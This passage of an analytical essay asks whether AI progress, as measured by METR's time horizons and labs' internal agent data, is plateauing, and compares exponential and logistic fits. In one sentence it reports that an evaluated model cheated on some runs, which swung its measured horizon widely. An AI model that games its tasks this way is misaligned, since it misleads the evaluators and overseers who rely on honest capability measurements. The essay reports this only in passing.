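If two models' estimates fall within each other's intervals, that is only weak evidence of a plateau. Suppose each interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and the errors are independent. The newer model's horizon must then be about 2.7 times the older one's before the difference is clear at the usual 95% standard, which takes nearly six months at the normal rate of progress. If each interval runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, as it very roughly does for Opus 4.6, the ratio must be about 7, which takes almost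 a year.

These waits are somewhat overestimated, because the models attempt the same tasks. If METR has misjudged the length of a task, the error affects both models and partly cancels out. Comparing the models task by task could therefore detect progress sooner than the published intervals suggest.

In a convincing plateau, the task horizons of several successive frontier models would show no upward trend for at least a year, even though the models came from more than one company and used increasing amounts of compute. The newest models would also have to still fail many of the suite's longest tasks, even though people had shown that those tasks were possible.

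Nguyen and Fithian suggest a plot that would help distinguish a real plateau from a task suite that has become too easy, although they designed it for another purpose. They fix a task length, such as 4 or 16 hours, and chart the probability of success by the model's release date. If the suite had become too easy, the lines for all lengths would end up close to 100%. In a real plateau, the line for 16-hour tasks might level off at a much lower level, such as 40%. On a chart of horizons alone, both situations could appear as a series of similar points at the top.

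The 80% horizon is also worth watching because it remained measurable longer. Before METR had results for Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's own capability index to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. METR's task suite could not test the 40-hour prediction. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. That is less than Todd predicted but well above the roughly one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6, a model only two months older. Someone who saw only the 50% result of "at least 16 hours" might have missed this gain in reliability.

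### Why the early 2026 suite could not reveal a plateau

Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and the longest took 30. When a model can do nearly every task in the suite, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half. One extra success or failure changes the success rate on those five tasks by 20 percentage points. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least 8 hours had measured human times in January.

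METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these results robust. The highest is nine times the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve far past the data. The highest and lowest differ by 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Someone looking for a plateau might have seen the start of one in the lowest result, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol no better than Opus 4.6, while the highest would have looked like an enormous acceleration.

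METR then added no models to its public chart for half a year, between Mythos Preview and its November update. This gap is not evidence about AI progress either, because METR has limited staff and needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation. It also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. For example, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

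### The November 2026 suite

The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November partly removed this obstacle by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. That would be about tenfold growth a year.

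If the figure refers to a 50% horizon and a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 and more than twice what the long-run trend implied. This is fairly strong evidence that growth on tasks with checkable answers had not stopped by the autumn. But a growth rate calculated from Mythos Preview's 16 hours and Astra's 40 would be unreliable, because the 16 hours is a lower bound and METR used different task suites for the two models.

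Timing long tasks also takes many hours of work. Four people each doing one 40-hour task need 160 hours, and a hundred such tasks would need 16,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Evaluators will be tempted to estimate the lengths instead. If they overestimated all the long tasks by a factor of two, every model near the top would gain an extra doubling in its measured time horizon. If those tasks were newly added, growth could seem to speed up just as models reached them. Underestimating the lengths could look like the start of a plateau.

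METR's new suite also includes more open-ended work, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models scored the arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. So far the tests show that models are weak at this work, but not that they have stopped improving. To show that progress on judgment had stopped, METR would have to test several generations of models, using a scale that can detect small improvements even among poor evaluations.

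### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AI models. In place of the straight line in log<sub>2</sub>(*t*), they used a flexible curve that can bend but never falls:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log<sub>2</sub>(*t*))

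The function *f* converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. All models share *f* and the slope *β*, but each has its own ability *α*. In a fuller version, groups of related tasks and individual tasks can also be harder or easier than their length suggests.

They split the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group after fitting the model to the other four. Both of their versions predicted better than a straight-line fit on all 12 scores they calculated.

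The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person half an hour is not much harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This raises doubt about the apparent speed-up after 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. Horizons could have grown quickly over that range simply because the longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

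However, the objection explains little of the speed-up. The new method mainly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and its estimates for the strongest models are almost the same as METR's. Growth also stayed fast after models left the flat stretch. In the 346 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 719, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. That is close to METR's figure of 89 days for all models since 2024, and about twice the long-run pace.

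Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their results give another reason to trust the shape of METR's published series. When they plotted the abilities *α* directly, rescaled to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996). METR's straight line can't follow the kink at 2 to 30 minutes, so its horizon estimates are closer to a measure of general ability on the whole suite. A model that METR places at 8 minutes may not have a true horizon of 8 minutes, but its distance from other models is probably about right.

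Their result matters more for tasks longer than those METR has had so far. They point out that *f* could be unusually flat or steep there too, and a steep stretch would look like a plateau. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit every four months, and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty up to 32 hours and three units after that. The horizon would double every four months until it reached 32 hours and then only once a year, although ability was rising as fast as before. A flat stretch could keep horizons growing quickly even if ability had almost stopped rising.

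Todd reports that many people expect tasks of several months to be little harder for a model than tasks of several weeks, because both should need the same planning and error correction. A reader of his essay replied that people don't work that way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years. Neither argument settles the question, but the success rates of many models on the same long tasks could, because they would show how difficulty rises with length.

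### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam objects that the tasks in METR's chart are too tidy, with little of the ambiguity of ordinary work. He uses data on what researchers asked agents to do, and finds that the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the tools.

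He compares these lengths with the horizons METR's chart would imply for current models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those of AI 2027, a scenario from 2025 in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, are more than 100 times as long.

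OpenAI has published its figures twice. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers January to July. An AI agent classified sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

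OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures up to October for tasks that agents completed on their own. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period, Naam says. Data from a single period can show a level but not whether it is growing.

Naam's comparison of levels is also weak evidence about a plateau because, as he notes, exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His more important claim is that growth at OpenAI fell far behind the forecasts between June and October.

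OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The last two come from drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates, with task lengths set to 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
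| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 80% success, the implied task length grew by less than a third in seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months, which supports Naam. At 50% success, it grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The choice of success rate therefore determines whether progress looks slow or rapid for the same agents doing the same work.

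The two results differ because the curve became flatter. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the implied improvement on short ones was small. If that is accurate, OpenAI's agents were starting to complete larger jobs some of the time without getting much more reliable on small ones. The slow growth at 80% is the relevant figure for a manager who wants to stop checking the agents' work. It is weak evidence of a general ceiling on capability, because success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled.

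The implied lengths at 80% are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied length would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, but he too relies on an adjustment and on only four months of results.

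### Why real-work horizons are shorter

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's workers are skilled but have little background on each task, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. People who know a project well can be much faster. Naam gives estimates of up to a tenfold difference, in which case a two-hour METR task might take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. Dividing by ten would reduce his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about 3-fold and 4-fold, or seven to eight months of progress at a doubling every four months.

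The benchmark side of his comparison is also an extrapolation. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours, which METR had not measured. METR found a horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though that compares different models.

Different standards of success account for some of the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program decides whether the model has passed. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed much less often when people judge the whole result. In OpenAI's data, a failure might mean that the agent couldn't do the task, that the request was unclear, or that a tool broke. Requests that no model could fulfil cap the success rate, just as faulty questions cap a benchmark score, so the 80% length may rise slowly as models improve. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody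 outside OpenAI can check how large it should be.

Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Across broader categories, the rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but time horizons of very different lengths.

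In some areas, the time a task takes people barely predicts how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that in 2026 Mertens and colleagues found a weak relationship across a broad range of paid work. In those areas, a flat horizon might only mean that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty.

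The most serious problem with using OpenAI's data to judge whether AI capability has plateaued is that researchers keep changing what they delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from this change rather than from better models. By October, the company's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, so they were unlikely to be delegating the same tasks.

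Suppose, as an invented example, that agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing code for running models, and always succeed at the rates above. If monitoring rises from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. Monitoring did become more common, according to OpenAI's September report.

The effect can also go the other way. Researchers who trust a new model may give it jobs they would previously have done themselves, and these are likely to be harder than other jobs of the same length. The success rate could then stay flat for months while the model improved. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger, so we can't use them to work out how much of the slow growth at 80% is due to the models.

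OpenAI or Google could test for a plateau by saving a sample of old requests, with the code and data as they were at the time, and giving them to each new model. The tasks would be as messy as real work but the same for every model. If several new models did no better on requests that earlier models had failed and people had since completed, that would be much stronger evidence of a plateau than a flat success rate on researchers' current requests, which change from month to month.

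## Can past data reveal a ceiling before it is reached?

Past data usually cannot reveal a ceiling until growth is about halfway to it. Before then, a curve that will soon level off and one that will keep rising for years differ by less than the measurement error. The data can show that growth has slowed, but only some months after it happens. The best-known attempt to find a ceiling in METR's time horizons implied one of about three and a half hours, but within two weeks METR had measured a model at about twelve hours.

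### How a logistic curve leaves its exponential

A quantity *y* that grows exponentially follows the equation

*y*′ = *k y*

where *y*′ is the speed of growth and *k* is a constant rate. Logistic growth adds one factor:

*y*′ = *k y* (1 − *y*/*L*)

*L* is the ceiling. While *y* is a small fraction of *L*, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the two equations are almost the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the difference as a quadratic term, *ky*²/*L*, which starts very small and eventually dominates.

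The logistic equation has the solution *y* = *L*/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>), with its inflection point at time *t*₀. The exponential that matches it in its earliest stage is *x* = *L*e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives

*y*/*x* = 1/(1 + e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>) = 1 − *y*/*L*

So when the logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is exactly that percentage below its exponential. The last column of the table shows this gap as a delay, for a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

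| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Delay behind the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 19 days |
| 25% | 25% | 7 weeks |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 4 months |
| 75% | 75% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months |

When capability is at a tenth of its ceiling, the inflection point is only about a year away, but progress is just 19 days behind an exponential trend. A company can easily delay a release by that much for reasons unrelated to any limit on capability.

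The measurements are much too coarse to detect an early shortfall from exponential growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The bottom of the interval is 47% below the estimate, so a single model's shortfall would not be as large as the margin of error until the model was almost at the inflection point.

Suppose a model's true horizon is 320 minutes and the ceiling is either 3,200 minutes (53 hours) or 32,000 minutes (533 hours). The model is 10% below the exponential curve if the lower ceiling is correct and 1% below it if the higher one is. An analyst would have to detect that small difference today to tell which ceiling is correct, even though one is ten times the other.

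Using many models helps because some of the errors average out. But the analyst also has to estimate the exponential from the same models, and if the later points have begun to fall below the earlier trend, they will pull the fitted line down too. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves to its horizons. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR also says it has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

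### Ceilings that leave no trace

If growth is logistic, the ceiling has some effect on the early data, however tiny, and three perfect measurements would be enough to determine the whole curve. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that the main difficulty is therefore ignorance of the form the slowdown will take, rather than measurement error.

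The damping term is the factor (1 − *y*/*L*), and the damping strengthens in exact proportion to *y*/*L*, the share of the ceiling reached. In an epidemic, this would be right if everyone had the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and met them equally often. Real people have overlapping circles of friends and change their behaviour when a disease spreads, so the damping follows a different formula and the curve is a different sigmoid.

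Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give an extreme example. They replace the damping term with

*H*(*y*) = min(1, 2 − 2*y*/*L*)

This equals 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential up to that point. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, and no one could tell them apart even with unlimited, error-free data.

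A shortage of training text could work in much the same way, because how much text exists hardly matters until developers have used most of it. A smooth record of past progress would then be no evidence of how near the limit is.

An analyst can still fit a logistic curve to such data and get an estimated ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues call the result spurious certainty. The fitted curves also tend to level off too early and too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

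Studies of simulated and real growth found that a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that simulated logistic data from only the early and middle stages were consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that forecasts of the total number of cases in Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point.

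Knowledge from outside the curve can reveal a ceiling better than curve-fitting can. Armstrong points out that a disease cannot infect more people than there are, so population size caps the epidemic. The Zika researchers knew that mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Nobody has a number like population size that would cap AI capability in general.

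### A ceiling of three and a half hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, appeared in February 2026. METR's original study had reported that a fitted sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and the Bastanis got a very different answer from newer data. They took METR's estimates for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

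horizon = *γ* σ(*δ*₁ × release date + *δ*₂)

Here *γ* is the ceiling, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the steepness and timing of the curve. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that recent progress lay on the nearly straight middle part of an S-curve and that a plateau could plausibly come soon.

That date roughly determines the ceiling. METR's original estimates for the leading models of 2025 were 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 94 for o3, 109 for Grok 4, 138 for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A logistic curve that passes near these points and has its inflection in early June levels off at about 215 minutes.

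METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, was already above that level. METR published it in December 2025, after the last of the 15 models but before the paper's date of 9 February. But the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate alone could not refute the curve.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and its corrected estimate of the model's time horizon is 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, which is above the fitted ceiling. That estimate uses METR's enlarged set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about five and a half hours. Even the bottom of METR's very wide first interval for Opus 4.6, 6 hours, was above that.

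In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but sees no reason why it should end just when someone analyses it. His criticism of the curve is fair, but it is a little hard on the researchers, who said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. The version they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still disclaim any forecast and call for better ways of evaluating such predictions.

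### Why the fit looked so good

Ge and the Bastanis compared curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. Their single sigmoid had an error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This means the sigmoid was typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

This is less decisive than it seems, because squaring errors measured in minutes gives little weight to models with short times. Predicting 150 minutes for the newest model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would be 13% below METR's estimate of 173 and would add 529 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting zero for GPT-4, which METR put at 5.4 minutes, would add only 29.

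When a curve's fit is judged in raw minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. In 2025 those horizons rose in a nearly straight line, which a sigmoid can match only around its inflection point. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so that an error of 13% counts equally at 5 minutes and at 5 hours. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because its parameters were chosen to minimise the error in raw minutes, while METR's were not.

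Ge and the Bastanis also tested both curves on the same models they used to fit them. A more flexible curve nearly always does well on such a test, and the sigmoid has one more parameter than the exponential. They acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair. With only 15 models, they had little data to set aside for testing. The next few releases provided a test on new data, and the single sigmoid failed it.

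### Two sigmoids multiplied together

The paper's second model is more interesting. It separates the base model from reasoning:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are both sigmoids in the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not use reasoning. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. On this account, base models were levelling off just as reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept total growth looking exponential. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

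Opus 4.6's result did not refute this version in the same way, because the predicted plateau was still some months off, but the predicted levels were too low. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, was also too low. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it gives a little over six hours in early July 2026. METR had already measured about 12 hours in February and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

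The predicted flattening has not appeared either. By November, on METR's longer tasks, recent models were completing work that takes a person about a week. OpenAI's pretraining losses fell faster in 2026, which fits poorly with an inflection point for base models in 2024, though those figures are too narrow to disprove it.

Ge and the Bastanis also prove a theorem about this kind of growth. They multiply *k* sigmoids, one per technology, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance *α* of at least 2:

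*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) × σ(*x* − 2*α*) × … × σ(*x* − *kα*)

Here *x* is time. Up to time zero, before any technology has matured, the product grows like e<sup>*kx*</sup>. From then until the last inflection point it is roughly

exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²)

After the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its maximum, so little growth remains. In the middle stretch, the growth rate is *k* − *x*/*α*. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0 as each one matures.

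The proof is sound but is little help in predicting when AI will stop improving, because it assumes a fixed number of technologies, *k*. It also describes growth that slows as each technology matures, whereas METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024. A new technology can explain the speed-up, and the paper's regression does include reasoning only from o1's release onward. But if new technologies can be added, *k* is not fixed, and the theorem no longer guarantees that improvement will end.

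The paper's conditional claim that growth needs new breakthroughs still holds. Ge and the Bastanis acknowledge that their model assumes this, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses the number of active research ideas to measure the supply of breakthroughs. The number rose after AlexNet (a 2012 image-recognition network), the Transformer (the 2017 design behind most language models) and the arrival of large language models. Each advance raised the ceiling, but later cycles levelled off sooner, and the number of active ideas about language models may already be declining. According to the study, the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion. The count also doesn't measure capability, and it could fall because researchers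 are concentrating on ideas that work.

### Four shapes for the same history

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's task results, using an item-response model in which the ability of new AI models changes with their release date. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve makes that growth accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve has a ceiling.

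The four versions differed by at most about six points on a standard measure of how well each predicts results left out of the fit. Moss treats them as fitting equally well, but their forecasts differ enormously.

| Shape of ability over time | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
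| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The past record therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should hardly change a forecaster's mind. As Moss says, "Your priors rule here." Ge and the Bastanis were right that the data were consistent with a plateau, but they had less reason to present the inflection point as a finding.

A METR researcher replied that the organisation had data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with the older models, and the scores were even closer, about three points apart. No smooth curve fitted the change of pace in 2024 well. A line with a break near the arrival of o1 might fit better, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves supports a break of that kind.

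Moss's estimates from the power-law version did not support growth slower than exponential. This is mild evidence that growth in horizons had not been gradually slowing by early 2026. It does not rule out Armstrong's abrupt kind of brake, which would not affect earlier growth.

The true uncertainty is larger than Moss's intervals because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. Many of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. This figure is second-hand, but errors near that size would make the results less reliable for long tasks, where a ceiling on the horizon would show first.

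### How long a slowdown takes to show

Noticing that growth has slowed is easier than predicting where it will stop. If horizons have been doubling three times a year and the pace drops to 1.5 doublings a year, new models fall another 1.5 doublings behind the old trend each year.

Suppose also that models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 suggests roughly this much, since it runs from 0.9 doublings below the estimate to 1.2 above, and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way. A model one doubling below the trend is then two standard deviations below it. The gap grows by 1.5 doublings a year, so it reaches one doubling after eight months.

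| New pace (doublings a year) | Shortfall after one year | Wait until a typical model is one doubling short |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 doublings | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 doublings | 8 months |
| 0 | 3 doublings | 4 months |

A complete halt would show up fairly quickly, but a mild slowdown could go unnoticed for two years. A logistic curve is one doubling below the exponential it first follows when it reaches its inflection point, so this test would detect the slowdown there, when the best model had already reached half the ceiling.

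Several models together give stronger evidence than one. If a new frontier model came out every two months after the drop from 3 to 1.5, the first three would fall an average of half a doubling below the old trend, or 1.7 standard errors. A fourth, at eight months, would raise the average shortfall to 0.63 doublings, or 2.5 standard errors. This takes about as long as waiting for one model to give a clear result, and the conclusion doesn't depend on a single release.

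These figures assume that we know the old trend exactly, which is optimistic. In January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. That interval is equivalent to 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, a range nearly as wide as the slowdown in the example.

False alarms are likely too. If the trend has not changed and errors follow a bell curve, about one model in 44 will still land at least two standard deviations below it. Among 20 models, the chance of at least one such result is 37%. An observer who announces a slowdown after a single disappointing model will probably do so within a few years, even if the trend continues. Requiring a second model to confirm the result greatly reduces this risk.

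An epidemic gives a real example of such a wait. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* fitted a model in which new cases are proportional to total cases raised to a power *p*, so that *p* = 1 means exponential growth. With ten days of data, the interval for *p* ran from about 0.5 to 1, so nobody could have ruled out exponential growth. With 20 days, the estimate was around 0.6 and the interval lay well below 1. The slower growth was therefore visible about three weeks before the epidemic peaked on day 43.

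The warning came early because the epidemic's growth rate had been falling almost from the start. In METR's data up to early 2026, by contrast, the doubling time had been getting shorter. The estimate of *p* also did not indicate when the epidemic would peak, because a curve with *p* = 0.6 grows more slowly than an exponential but has no ceiling.

### How often technologies stop improving

If the curve can't show whether a ceiling is near, a forecaster can check how often other technologies have stopped improving. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looks at 11 series, including farm tractor efficiency, record land speeds and record bridge spans. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted an average of 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted an average of 21.

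Plateaus are therefore common. The 23 periods total about 460 years of progress, with roughly one plateau per 26 years. If AI resembled these technologies, the chance of a plateau beginning in the next two years would be about 8%.

At least 14 of the 18 plateaus also gave way to new progress. Tractor efficiency, however, was still flat when its data ended in 1970, and the altitude record for crewed flight has stood since about then. Many of the plateaus would count as lulls under a strict definition, although the one in the height of the tallest structures lasted 46 years.

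In the most striking case, lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and the record then stayed the same for 19 years. This shows that even very fast progress can stop for a long time.

The sample has obvious weaknesses. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and two of them, in the energy of particle accelerators, were only slowdowns. The shortest plateau lasted five years, so the method probably misses brief ones. Several coincided with the Second World War, which diverted research money and staff. Fuel costs, regulation and physical limits may explain others. These causes have very different implications for AI, where spending has been growing rapidly.

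Alexander's main example is the airspeed record. By his account, it rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it approached its limits and then giving way to a better one. The last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. He thinks a good engineer could have worked out the ramjet's limit, and a good economist the lack of demand for anything faster, without fitting a curve to past records.

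Forecasters who expect growth to level off have often been wrong for years on end. Alexander cites A. E. Hoekstra's chart of solar power forecasts from the World Energy Outlook, an annual report by the International Energy Agency. Year after year, the report forecast that installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake when it repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates would ease. Sandberg and colleagues add forecasts of peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and by 2021 a long series of later predictions had also failed.

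People collected these examples to illustrate mistaken forecasts, so we can't use them to estimate how often a forecast of levelling-off is right. They do show that identifying a plausible limit, such as the finite amount of oil, isn't enough to predict when a trend will end.

### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes using Lindy's law when we know nothing about what drives a trend. The law holds that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has, because an observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

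The figure comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *a* + *x* is (*a*/(*a* + *x*))<sup>*s*</sup>. For the median remaining life to equal the present age, *s* has to be 1. The chance of ending within *x* years is then

*x*/(*a* + *x*)

By that formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within the next two years, a 50% chance of ending within seven, and a 25% chance of lasting more than another 21.

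The result depends heavily on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, 1956 | 70 years | 3% |

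Alexander also says that a trend's age should be measured from its last change. METR's horizons changed pace in 2024, so by that standard the first row is a better choice than the one he made. But the 50% is then the chance of any further change in the trend, including another acceleration. Even his 22% overstates the chance of a plateau, unless every change would be a halt.

Lindy's law also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People ask whether AI has reached a ceiling when a model disappoints them or when spending becomes so large that it seems unsustainable. If such moments are more common near the end of a trend, Lindy's law understates the risk that the trend will end soon, but it may not if they mostly reflect the mood after a weak release, as in 2024 and 2025.

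The law's forecast depends on how many years a trend has lasted, but progress in AI depends on inputs that have been multiplying every year. Seven more years of the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute would mean almost 80,000 times as much, which nobody could afford at anything near present prices. The trend could therefore end well before its age suggests, unless better methods or much cheaper chips reduced the spending it requires. This is consistent with Alexander's view, because he recommends the law only to people who treat AI as a black box. Anyone with good information about chips, power, data and research methods should use that instead.

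## Do new methods extend progress or only postpone its end?

New methods have extended progress so far. Reasoning models raised scores in one jump and then made them rise faster, and by November 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown some analysts had expected. The most likely next source of gains is AI that helps researchers build better AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably for this reason, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

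### Two more ways to spend compute

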